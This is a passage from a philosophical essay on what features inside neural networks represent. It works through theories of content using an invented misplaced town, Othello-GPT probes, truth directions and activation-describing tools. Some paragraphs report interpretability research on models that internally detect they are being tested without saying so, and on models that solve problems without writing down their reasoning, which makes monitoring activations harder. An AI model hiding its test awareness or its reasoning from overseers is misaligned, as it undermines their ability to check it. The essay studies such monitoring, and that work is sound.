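training:       tower → observers → writers → text → weights

↘

activation

↗
this occasion:  user's whim → typed sentence → tokens
```

The tower's location affected the network during training, through the many people who wrote that the tower is in Paris. It did not cause the user to type this sentence. If a feature responds differently to "Rome" and "Paris" here, the difference comes from the weights. The weights and the tokens together determine the activation, so earlier causes in either chain affect it only through them.

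The three kinds of training also connect the network to the world in different ways. Developers often train an image model on labels from people who saw the photographs but never the dogs. If a papier-mâché dog fools these people, they label its photograph "dog", and training strengthens the network's response to that photograph. The label therefore depends on the dog only through the photograph, whereas the postman's bite came directly from the dog.

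A text model learns to predict the next token, which usually comes from the same writer as the tokens before it. If the writer wrongly thinks that a shop is shut, the rest of the paragraph will fit the mistake. Within a single text, a network therefore predicts better by following the writer's beliefs than by following the facts. The facts matter more across texts, because writers who have observed the same thing often agree without copying one another.

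The agent is the most like the postman of the three, because its reward depends on what happened, or at least on a measurement of it.

### Labels from the strongest inputs

The directions that a sparse autoencoder finds are unlabelled. To label one, a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate it most and notes what they have in common. Researchers then test the label by how well it predicts the direction's activation on other text. OpenAI researchers automated this procedure for single neurons in 2023. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers recognised that the test can't distinguish a label that captures what a direction does from one that captures something correlated with it. A label that does well on the test may therefore fail on different data.

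Labeling a feature from the inputs that most activate it resembles the statistical theories of content, except that it doesn't compare the links in the causal chain. Suppose that the 100 images that most activate a feature are all photographs of dogs. Each one resulted from a chain that ran from a dog to light from the dog to a pattern of pixels. The images fit the labels "dog" and "dog-like arrangement of pixels" equally well, but "dog" seems more natural because people who look at photographs notice the dogs. With a text model, the inputs are passages that mention dogs, and they fit both "dog" and "text about dogs".

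Cleaner features wouldn't solve the distality problem. A well-known unit in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into single units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence, and reports that after ordinary improvements to network design, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret. Such units would help with the disjunction problem, but one that responds only to cat faces could still track cats, pictures of cats or an arrangement of pixels.

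To separate these candidates, researchers need inputs where one link in the causal chain is present without another, such as a photograph of a toy cat, which looks like a cat but wasn't caused by one. If a feature responds to the same subject in several languages, or in both pictures and text, that is also evidence against it being about any single pattern of input, though it could still be about a disjunction of such patterns.

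### What an intervention adds

In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld take as the best available standard, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and put in one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". (The features belonged to a second network that imitates the model, but the answer came from the model itself.)

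The intervention shows that the feature helps to produce the answer rather than just accompanying questions about Texas, and it shows something about how the rest of the network uses the feature. It is much weaker evidence of what the feature tracks, because it changes what happens after the feature, and the candidates for the feature's content differ in what happens before it. The feature might track the state of Texas or only the way people write about Texas. In either case, replacing it with its Californian counterpart should lead to "Sacramento", because that is what people write when they name California's capital.

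Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, altered a state connected with reward in Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, followed by a user's request for an odd number, and the model answered 42. They had a tool describe the activation at one token, changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activation. The model then gave odd answers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation.

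Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might instead represent the instructions, or be a disposition towards a certain output, since a state of either kind would respond to the change in the same way. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the state follows rewards or text about rewards, because the prompt described a reward, and that description caused the activation whether or not anybody would ever pay the reward.

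### Board positions in models trained on game moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each new disc turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves that give the square where each player put a disc but not which discs turned over. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to predict legal moves.

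A probe may seem to find the board in the model's activations when it is only using what the list of moves makes obvious. To check this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well one can predict the contents of each square from who placed the disc there, ignoring every disc that later turned over. The comparison uses linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations:

| What the prediction uses | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
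|---|---|---|
| who placed each disc | 80% correct | 81% correct |
| linear probe on the activations | 74% correct | 99% correct |

The probe does worse than the simple rule at identifying which squares are black, so its score on that task is no evidence that the network has computed the state of the board. But it is almost perfect at identifying which discs belong to the player about to move, so the network must have computed which discs turned over.

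In the original experiment, Kenneth Li's team used nonlinear probes, whose error fell from 26.2 per cent on an untrained network to 1.7 per cent on the trained one, as *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports. But a probe this complex might calculate the board itself instead of reading it from the network, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this doubt in 2023 by finding that linear probes work if they classify discs as "mine" or "theirs". They also found that a linear probe can detect which discs a move flips, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* studied seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found further evidence that such models learn the board.

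Interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its internal information about the board. When researchers changed the activations to match a board with one disc flipped, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the actual one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had some effect and editing several layers worked better. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to hearing a creature call out legal moves during your game, then discovering that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board.

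These experiments exclude one near candidate, the record of who placed each disc, but they can't exclude all of them. The moves fully determine the position, so a disc on a certain square is mine if and only if the moves so far form one of a huge set of possible lists. A papier-mâché dog can produce the retinal pattern of a dog when no dog is present, but in a legal game the moves can't form one of these lists unless the disc is mine.

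The current position also isn't a distant cause of the activation, as a dog is of R. Both result from the earlier moves:

```
                ↗  tokens    →  activation
earlier moves
                ↘  position  →  legal next moves
```

The network learned to predict which moves are legal. Once we know the position and whose turn it is, the earlier moves add no information about that. This gives us a reason to mention the position when we explain why the network predicts well, even though the list of moves is nearer to the activation in the causal chain.

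An edit could even create a position that no legal game can reach. If the model still predicted the right moves for that position, we could explain its success by the position, but not by any list of moves that leads there.

"The position" here means the board state that follows from the moves under the rules, not an arrangement of physical discs. Suppose two people play with a real set and one forgets to turn a disc over. If they give the model their list of moves, its activations will be the same as if the disc had been turned over, so the activations will not match the discs on the table.

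Garg makes similar comparisons for other features, with mixed results. Earlier researchers had found that a linear probe can predict a place's coordinates from the activations its name produces. If a network's features resemble a map, that is one kind of evidence that they are about places and not just names. But for places around the world, the spelling of the name alone explains 61 per cent of the variation in location. The probes explain much of the rest, but for places in New York City they predict location about as well as spelling does.

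Another set of probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, and a program given only the words of the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the results can't show whether the features track the user's attributes or only the user's words.

### Being true, being believed and being written

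Several groups of researchers have found a direction in language models' activations that separates true sentences from false ones. It is tempting to say that this direction represents truth. But in the text that trains a model, true sentences also tend to be sentences that people believe and often write. These properties belong to different links in the text model's chain, and they can come apart:

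| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Often written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | no | in Darwin's day | in older texts |
| Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street | no | no | yes |
| A certain village has 212 inhabitants | yes | no | hardly ever |

The wording of a sentence is nearer to the activation than any of these properties. Garg found that wording alone predicts truth with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy in some collections of test sentences, such as comparisons between numbers. High accuracy on such sentences is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording. But when Garg trained a wording-based classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49 per cent, no better than guessing. A published probe trained and tested on the same sets had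 reached 97 per cent. The probe must have used some property, other than wording, that both sets of sentences share.

Researchers disagree about how well truth probes generalise. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common methods don't produce a reliable direction that transfers to new material. They also found that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, with a third signal for statements that are neither. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well. It describes an ideal probe as one that detects whether the model believes a text is true, which is different from detecting whether the text is true.

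To separate truth from belief, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used false statements that people once accepted. They had models take on the personas of ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each persona they wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They measured truth scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false sentences and 1 is the average for true ones. The results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of further training were:

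| Further training | Rise in truth score of the false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers in the persona's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| deeper training in the persona's character | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| training that made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The misaligned model had no historical persona, and the claims in its row are different ones, including denials of historical atrocities.)

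After training on answers in the persona's voice, the model identified itself as the persona 98 per cent of the time, but the average truth score of the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. The direction therefore doesn't simply follow what the current speaker would say. But these false beliefs already scored about 0.38 before that training, more than a third of the way from false to true. Claims that many people once believed may score higher because old texts assert them, or they may just be harder to recognise as false. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

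A more direct test is to change what the model's training text asserts while the facts stay the same. Sturgeon and colleagues report that Slocum and colleagues did this in 2025, and that training on false claims produced beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge, though beliefs that contradicted basic facts remained fragile. To the extent that this works, what the model treats as true depends on the text it learned from.

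The method of *Social Priors* (2026) could test whether the truth direction tracks the text. It finds the direction once, in an ordinary version of Qwen3-32B, and applies it unchanged to 15 models adapted to different "worlds" with conflicting claims. If the direction tracks what a model has learned to accept, each model should score its own world's claims above the rival claims, and the order should reverse when researchers negate the claims.

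In the adapted models, a true ordinary statement still had a 94 to 100 per cent chance of scoring higher on the direction than a false one, depending on the model. But a threshold that let through only 1 per cent of false statements typically rejected half of the true ones.

A simple experiment suggests why a text model would have such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a network learns from artificial texts that each give an attribute to one subject and then to another. Every subject has exactly one true attribute. Most texts are truthful, a few contain random errors, and truthfulness in one part of a text makes it more likely in the next. Suppose that both attributes are true in 90 per cent of texts and both are false in the rest. A network that ignores the first attribute can predict the second correctly at most 90 per cent of the time. But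 whether the first attribute is true shows whether the second will be, so the network makes better predictions if it keeps track of whether the text is truthful.

But in this artificial world, errors are rare and random, so a subject's true attribute is also the one that most often appears with it. The experiment shows how a network can learn to separate true from false without any contact with the facts, but not what it would do if most writers made the same mistake. In that case, a network trained only on their texts would have to infer the truth from other things they wrote.

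### Tools that turn activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into a second model's prompt and asks the second model questions about them. The problem of labelling remains, because the second model can draw its description from the wrong source.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such tools on questions like what currency a country uses. With Llama 3 as the model under study, the tools answered 64 and 38 per cent of the questions correctly. The same model, given only the original text, also answered 64 per cent correctly. With another model, Ministral, the text alone gave better results than either tool. When the describing model had learned a fact that the model under study hadn't, it often used that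 fact in its answer. The word "dollar" in a description may therefore reflect the describing model's training rather than anything in the activation.

Natural language autoencoders, which produced the description in the reward experiment, use two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations in the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested.

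The descriptions often contained false claims about the input, though these were usually related to it. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't include. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur in several descriptions and check them by other methods.

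A description can be good enough to recreate an activation without being true of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructing half of one such autoencoder to rank descriptions of activations. The right description ranked above a description of an unrelated activation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original ranked higher in only 60 per cent of 35 cases, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The distality problem often involves differences this small. "The user is Russian" and "the text resembles what Russian speakers write" name different links in the causal chain, but they could lead to much the same reconstruction.

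The same difficulty arises when researchers ask whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that mentioned testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned testing in its answers. Such descriptions became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking artificial wording or benchmark format would show the same pattern. A test affects the model only through the text it receives, so the same words typed by a real user would produce the same activations.

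A tool's failure to report a concept also doesn't show that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether an oracle can put that concept into words.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that monitor activations directly. One reason is that a model like Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more.

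## Which theories can be applied to trained networks

Anyone who monitors a model's activations needs to know what those activations are about, and theories of content written for minds give different answers. An invented example shows the differences. A river runs from north to south past twenty towns, ten on each bank. Quillby stands on the east bank, but an old guidebook put it on the west bank, and most later writers copied the mistake. A language model is trained on text in which 90 per cent of the documents that give Quillby's location put it on the west bank. The documents about the other nineteen towns are right.

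The model has a feature, F, that becomes active when the input is about the location of any of eleven towns, namely the ten western ones and Quillby. When F is active, the model goes on to place the town on the west bank, so a user who asks about Quillby gets a wrong answer. F could represent any of four things:

| What F might represent | Is that so for Quillby? |
|---|---|
| the town lies on the west bank | no |
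| most people who write about the town believe it lies there | yes |
| most texts about the town put it there | yes |
| one of a certain set of token patterns is present | yes |

If F represents the town's location, it misrepresents Quillby, much as R misrepresents a papier-mâché dog. On the other three readings, F is accurate and only the writers are mistaken.

### Dependence and several routes

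Statistical theories need probabilities, which a researcher can measure in a network by running it on any chosen inputs and recording F. Quillby has never moved, so we can't correlate F with changes in its location and have to compare different towns instead. When F is active, the probability that the town is in the west is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the probability that most texts put it in the west is 1. F shares 0.76 bits of mutual information with a town's actual location and 0.99 bits with the location most texts give. The forward probabilities are both 1, since F is active for every western town and every town that most texts put in the west.

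In this example, F has as much mutual information with writers' beliefs as with their claims. An invented town in a popular novel would distinguish the two, because every text about it might put it on the west bank although nobody believes it exists. If F is active for that town too, it depends more on the claims than on the beliefs. But F has at least as much mutual information with the tokens as with the claims, the beliefs or any other earlier cause, because with fixed weights the tokens determine exactly how active F is.

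Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that if a probe can almost always tell from a system's activations whether a cat is present, the activations probably represent the cat. A probe that used F to predict the bank would get 19 of the 20 towns right if a researcher took the correct answers from an accurate map, and all 20 if they came from the guidebook. The scores would differ only because of Quillby, where the map and the guidebook disagree. A researcher who saw only the 95 per cent score could easily attribute the one error to noise.

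*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models learn patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world itself. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) answers this kind of argument by pointing out that people also depend on testimony for much of what they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) objects that people often use words for things that are absent, past or fictional. In the example, the indirect link is strong, at 0.76 bits, which makes the location a serious candidate for what F represents, but not necessarily the best one.

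Dretske's argument from several routes rules out single token patterns as what F is about, because F may respond to "on the west bank", to the same phrase in French and to a remark that the town faces Quillby's rival across the water. But the argument only gets us to the claim that these paraphrases share, and most of the paraphrases about Quillby can be traced to one guidebook.

Other texts give evidence about a town's location without stating which bank of the river it is on. A letter might describe the sun rising over the river, and a flood report might mention water in the easternmost streets. Each implies that the town is on the west bank. Traced back, the causal chains behind the letter and the report first meet at the town, not at anyone's claim about it. A researcher could give the model several such clues about an unfamiliar town and see whether F becomes active. If it does, F isn't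 just responding to different ways of stating that a town is on the west bank.

The clues would point the other way for Quillby, since its residents see the sun set over the river. A model that counted 900 copied statements as one piece of evidence might rely on the residents' accounts, but the model in the example doesn't count them that way.

Even if F responded to clues about every other town, it could still be about something nearer, namely the text's implication that the town is western. Plain statements and clues both carry this implication, and a forged letter would too. Dretske tried to rule out such rivals by appealing to animals that can always learn new signs, but once training ends, a network's weights fix its response to every possible input. A prompt can still introduce a new sign, for example by stipulating that "zorb" means "west". Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as genuine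 learning, although its effects disappear when the conversation ends. The new sign also reaches F as text, so it adds another input without showing that the inputs have a place in common.

### Training as a learning history

Dretske's 1981 theory needs a training period that ends. Networks have one, since their weights stop changing on a definite date, though developers sometimes resume training later. Fodor's objection that nothing marks the end of learning therefore doesn't apply to them. His other objection concerns what would have happened if a fox had appeared during training. Researchers can test this in a network by saving the weights at any stage and running them on any input.

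During training, F indicated the usual claim. F could not have guaranteed the location, because the mistaken documents about Quillby were in the training text from the start. If developers had instead left Quillby out of the training text, and the model had first read the guidebook's claim in a user's prompt, F would have indicated both the location and the claim perfectly throughout training. Dretske's theory then wouldn't determine which of them F represents.

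Prinz's theory requires an incipient cause, which is hard to find in a network. Training starts from random weights and each batch of documents changes them slightly, so F forms over a great many changes. We could pick the first document that moved the weights towards F, but if the documents had been in a different order, another would have come first and much the same feature would probably have formed. It is more plausible to count everything that contributed, including the texts about all eleven towns and, farther back, the ten western towns and the guidebook's mistake. Quillby was never on the west bank, so its being there can't be one of the causes.

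Prinz's other condition also favours the texts. In a nearby world where one of the western towns moves across the river after training, F stays active for it because the weights haven't changed. If a prompt describes the move, F may become inactive, but it would be responding to the prompt, and would do the same if the description were false.

### Whether the model's words refer to the town

A different kind of historical theory concerns what words refer to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved this, so when Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. Nothing Luke believes would pick Peano out, but his word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern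 and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer in the same way, because its inputs are words with a history rather than bare shapes.

On this view, the model's word "Quillby" would refer to the real town even if every document in the text collection were wrong about Quillby. The model's answer would then be a false claim about the town. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what F represents. The answer could be false about the town while F, inside the model, accurately represents what most texts claim. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only the model's words.

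Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends on the model belonging to the linguistic community, which they leave open. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker can borrow a name's reference only by intending to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such implicit intention may be necessary, but warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community. But if the intention needs content of its own, we can't use the reference of the model's words to explain the content of its internal states.

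Grindrod (2024) also recommends starting from theories of linguistic content instead of mental content, and applies Gareth Evans's work on names and Millikan's teleosemantics to language models. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended the view that AI systems can refer. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever thought that the standard theories needed changing first because of "crippling anthropocentric biases". In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider whether AI systems could differ from humans both in their contents and in the facts that fix those contents. If so, F might represent none of the four candidates but, for instance, a mixture of location, reputation and document style that helps to predict words and that no human language has a term for.

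### Asymmetric dependence with frozen weights

Fodor's theory requires laws that hold at the present moment, and in a network we can find out which of these laws depend on which others. Suppose a law connects western towns with feature F through texts and then tokens. If the tokens could no longer activate F, neither could the towns. But if all ten western towns moved across the river tomorrow, the same tokens would still activate F, because the weights are frozen. So the law about location depends on the law about tokens, not the reverse.

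In a similar example from Williams, a model that nobody retrained would still answer "Warsaw" if Poland moved its capital to Kraków. There is some doubt about how to imagine breaking a law in a person's case, but much less in a network's, because the weights are a definite set of numbers that change only when someone changes them.

The token law does depend on the location historically. If western towns had never led people to write "west bank", the model would not have learned to connect those tokens with F. But Fodor's third condition excludes this kind of dependence, and without that condition the theory would become an account of learning.

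The individual token patterns don't depend on one another either, so strictly speaking none of them meets Fodor's conditions. As with R, the disjunction of all of them comes closest. Fodor resisted that result by claiming that the list of patterns is too open-ended to appear in a law. That claim is harder to maintain here. A model accepts inputs only up to a certain length from a fixed vocabulary, so the list is finite, and the network itself is an exact rule for producing it.

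Goldstein and Levinstein test models against two other conditions from Fodor's work. A representation must help to cause behaviour, and it must do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. A network can meet both conditions. A researcher could switch F off to show that it causes the answer "west bank", and the model might then infer that a traveller from the east must cross the river to reach Quillby. But both conditions concern F's effects, which are compatible with all four candidates.

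### Whether gradient descent gives features functions

Function-based theories need a process that preserves states because of what they did. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that training can be such a process. It sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying information about it.

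Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that language can produce only concepts about grounding (descriptions of how representations relate to things), not the relation itself. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks more descriptions would be enough, but it doesn't directly answer the argument about selection, because a training history is a process, not a description.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, isn't much like natural selection. In evolution, many variants exist and some leave more descendants. Training normally involves one network and doesn't require competition with others. After a batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then changes the weights to reduce it. Williams relies on Shea's broader view, on which learning from feedback also creates functions. That seems reasonable,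 since F's weights have their present values because values like these reduced error in the past.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory that grounds content in evolutionary history alone is hard to apply to language models, which did not evolve. Shea's theory avoids this problem but still requires some history. Copying a trained model to another computer preserves that history, because the copy has its weights as a result of the training. A file of random numbers that happened to match those weights would lack that history, as Swampman does.

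It is less clear that each part of a network has its own function. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, a dialogue for researchers who study the insides of networks, suggests that a network could recognise horses perfectly even if each part responded to a strange mixture of things, as long as the mixtures cancelled out. Gradient descent adjusts every weight separately, but always for its effect on the total error, so F might have been useful only in combination with other features. Researchers would need to show that F makes its own contribution before assigning it a function.

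Millikan's theory also needs a consumer. The later layers seem to qualify, because they use F to produce the answer and were trained together with the earlier layers that produce F. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics assumes organised downstream use and so can't explain how representation begins. At the start of training, when the weights are random, the later layers don't use anything in an organised way. This leaves a gap in the explanation of how F became a representation, but it doesn't prevent us from using the theory to determine what F represents in the trained network.

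### What prediction error selects for

The later layers do their job when they predict the next token well. The training penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Consider the point in each document about Quillby where the writer names the bank, and compare two ways of predicting it:

| Prediction | Average penalty |
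|---|---|
| 90% "west", 10% "east" | 0.47 bits |
| 10% "west", 90% "east" | 3.00 bits |

The second prediction favours the truth, and training penalises it more than six times as heavily as the first. For the other nineteen towns, the truth and the text agree, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. Wherever they differ, predicting the text gives a lower error than predicting the truth.

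On Neander's account, the toad's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to worms. The relation is reversed in a text-trained model, which keeps track of places, if it does so at all, as a means of predicting words. Shea's rule gives a similar result. What writers usually say about a town's location directly explains why F helps to predict the next words in a text, whereas the location itself explains this only if we add that most writers get locations right.

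Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but argue that this can give rise to a further function. Their best example is a model like Othello-GPT, where training can select for keeping track of the board because the legal moves depend on where the pieces are. Writers, by contrast, don't have to make their sentences fit Quillby's position.

Goldstein and Levinstein also acknowledge that the first stage of training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but they conclude from research on models' activations that models do represent the world. Williams describes how prediction alone could lead to this. A model might first represent the actual facts, then adjust its answer when the text seems to come from someone who knows little geography. If this happened in the example, the model would represent Quillby as eastern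 and add the common mistake afterwards, and F would belong to the later step.

Williams suggests testing such a proposal by changing a model's activations to match the world more closely, then changing them to match the statistics of language more closely, and comparing the effects on success. For a model trained only on prediction, success means giving high probability to the words people actually write. Real cases like Quillby make this test possible. For example, texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, although Canberra is the capital.

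Suppose switching F off for Quillby replaces the first prediction in the table with the second. The answer becomes true, but the penalty rises from 0.47 to 3.00 bits, so we have damaged the model by the standard it was trained on. Williams makes the same point about an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who pushed two models' activations away from the correct coordinates of cities and found that the models then named the wrong country more often. The models were trained only to predict, so Williams thinks the experimenters should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. The experimenters also didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing a match to patterns in the text.

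Prediction may favour the writer's belief over the claims in texts generally. Within a single sincere document, the belief is a common cause of the earlier words, which activate F, and of the later words, which F helps to predict:

```
                                     ↗  earlier words  →  F
town or guidebook  →  writer's belief
                                     ↘  later words  →  prediction error
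```

The diagram has the same shape as the one for the postman, in which the dog caused both R and the bite. We can test whether F follows individual writers by giving the model a letter from a Quillby resident who describes the sunset over the river. If F becomes inactive, it is probably following what this writer believes. If F stays active while a later layer changes the answer to "east", it is closer to a summary of what most texts claim. In fiction, the story the writer has in mind matters, whatever the writer believes.

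In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a related conclusion. He treats a language model as a scientific model and concludes that it is a model of a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, not of the world directly.

### Reward from people and from results

Most chatbots are trained further using people's comparisons of answers, and learn to produce the kind people prefer. The raters' instructions usually require answers to be truthful. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives a model's states functions that involve the world, because the standard for a good answer now depends on the facts. Williams agrees that such training can select against false answers because they are false.

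*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes this from within teleosemantics. It concludes that after the first stage of training, features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs. The Quillby example supports this conclusion. If nine raters in ten learned their geography from the guidebook, they will reward the answer "west bank". Given what a rater believes, the town's real position makes no further difference to the reward. Developers often train a second network on the raters' choices and use it to supply the reward, which adds another causal step between the town and the model.

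A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that the raters' task is to reward true answers, so a rater who rewards "west bank" has failed at that task. But this bases the function on the developers' intentions, which already have content. A better reply is that some raters check the answers. If they look up each town on an accurate map, or visit it, a false answer about Quillby loses its reward because it is false. How far human feedback makes content about the world depends on how the raters reach their judgements.

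A model's reward can depend on results instead of anyone's opinion. Suppose a delivery company retrains the model to send vans, rewarding it only when the parcel arrives, and F now makes a van go to the west bank. When F is active, the parcel arrives if the town is on the west bank and not otherwise, whatever texts or their writers claim. The town's location explains the success, as prey explains the frog's meals, so consumer-based theories now select the location as what F is about.

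Suppose the retraining covers the other nineteen towns but not Quillby. For all nineteen, the town's location agrees with what most texts claim, so the correlations don't change. But F has now helped deliver parcels, and it did so because the towns were where it sent the vans. When the first parcel for Quillby comes in, F becomes active and the van crosses to the wrong bank. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, F has misrepresented Quillby. Before the retraining, the same activation, produced by the same tokens, accurately represented what most texts claim.

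If the retraining had included Quillby, failed deliveries would have weakened Quillby's connection with F. Outcome training can therefore correct the mistake as well as make it count as a mistake.

The result depends on how the company measures arrival. If it gives the reward whenever the van's coordinates match an address list copied from the guidebook, F's success depends on the list. F also helped to predict text during the first stage of training, and it may have kept that function too if the company's model still writes travel brochures. Theories based on functions have no obvious rule for weighing a long history of prediction against a short history of deliveries.

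On these theories, attaching a text-trained model to a van without retraining it wouldn't change what F represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break instructions into steps. The language model wasn't trained on whether the robot's actions succeeded. Adding a camera isn't enough either, because a model can learn to match pictures with captions without any reward that depends on the world. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer systems more promising, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception, action and success.

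### Labels for different purposes

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to ignore training history. On its account, a system's function is what people design, deploy or use it for, and a part's function is whatever it does to contribute to that, even if nobody knows how the part works. For example, Roman concrete lasted in seawater because its minerals formed tiny structures, and forming them was the minerals' function even though no Roman had heard of them. If a company deploys the model to answer factual questions, F's function is to carry information about where towns are, and it misrepresents Quillby even without retraining.

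The proposal fits the way engineers look for faults. It also implies that if two companies ran identical copies of the model, one to answer questions and the other to imitate old guidebooks, F would misrepresent Quillby only in the first copy. Dennett would accept this, as he did for the drinks machine. The proposal can't serve as a general theory of content, because it relies on users' intentions, which must already have content, but it is about AI systems, not minds.

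Egan's view goes further. On her view, the label given to F depends on the purpose of the explanation and is not part of what F really does. Another comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I* similarly treats the statement that a feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge as shorthand for predictions about what researchers will see if they suppress or strengthen the feature.

Different tasks therefore call for different labels for F. A monitor meant to find false statements should interpret F as "this town is on the west bank" and compare that with an accurate map. A monitor that only checks whether the model's answers agree with its internal states will miss the mistake about Quillby, because F and the answer agree, but it can catch an answer that the model internally treats as false. "Most texts put this town in the west" is the better label for predicting how the model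 will continue a travel article. An engineer who wants to know why a misspelling of "Quillby" leaves F inactive needs to look at the token patterns.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a harder goal, "thought logging", or recording all of a system's relevant attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, over time. Each log entry has to name a proposition. "The model believes that Quillby is on the west bank" and "the model believes that most texts put Quillby there" are different entries, and only the first records a false belief, so whoever writes the log has to choose between them. Chalmers considers philosophical theories of content alongside probes and sparse autoencoders as ways of finding such attitudes.

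Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. F could do well on all four. It is right about 19 of the 20 towns, it need never place a town on both banks, it works the same way for every town, and the model uses it to answer. But it would do equally well if it represented what most texts claim. The criteria help decide whether a state is like a belief, but finding out what the belief is about requires a further test, such as checking F on a town that most texts get wrong.

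The table shows what each theory implies for F. "Text-trained" means trained only to predict text, and "outcome-trained" means retrained on deliveries, with a reward that depends on the parcel arriving.

| Theory | What it requires | Text-trained | Outcome-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical dependence | probabilities across many inputs | token patterns | token patterns or other inputs |
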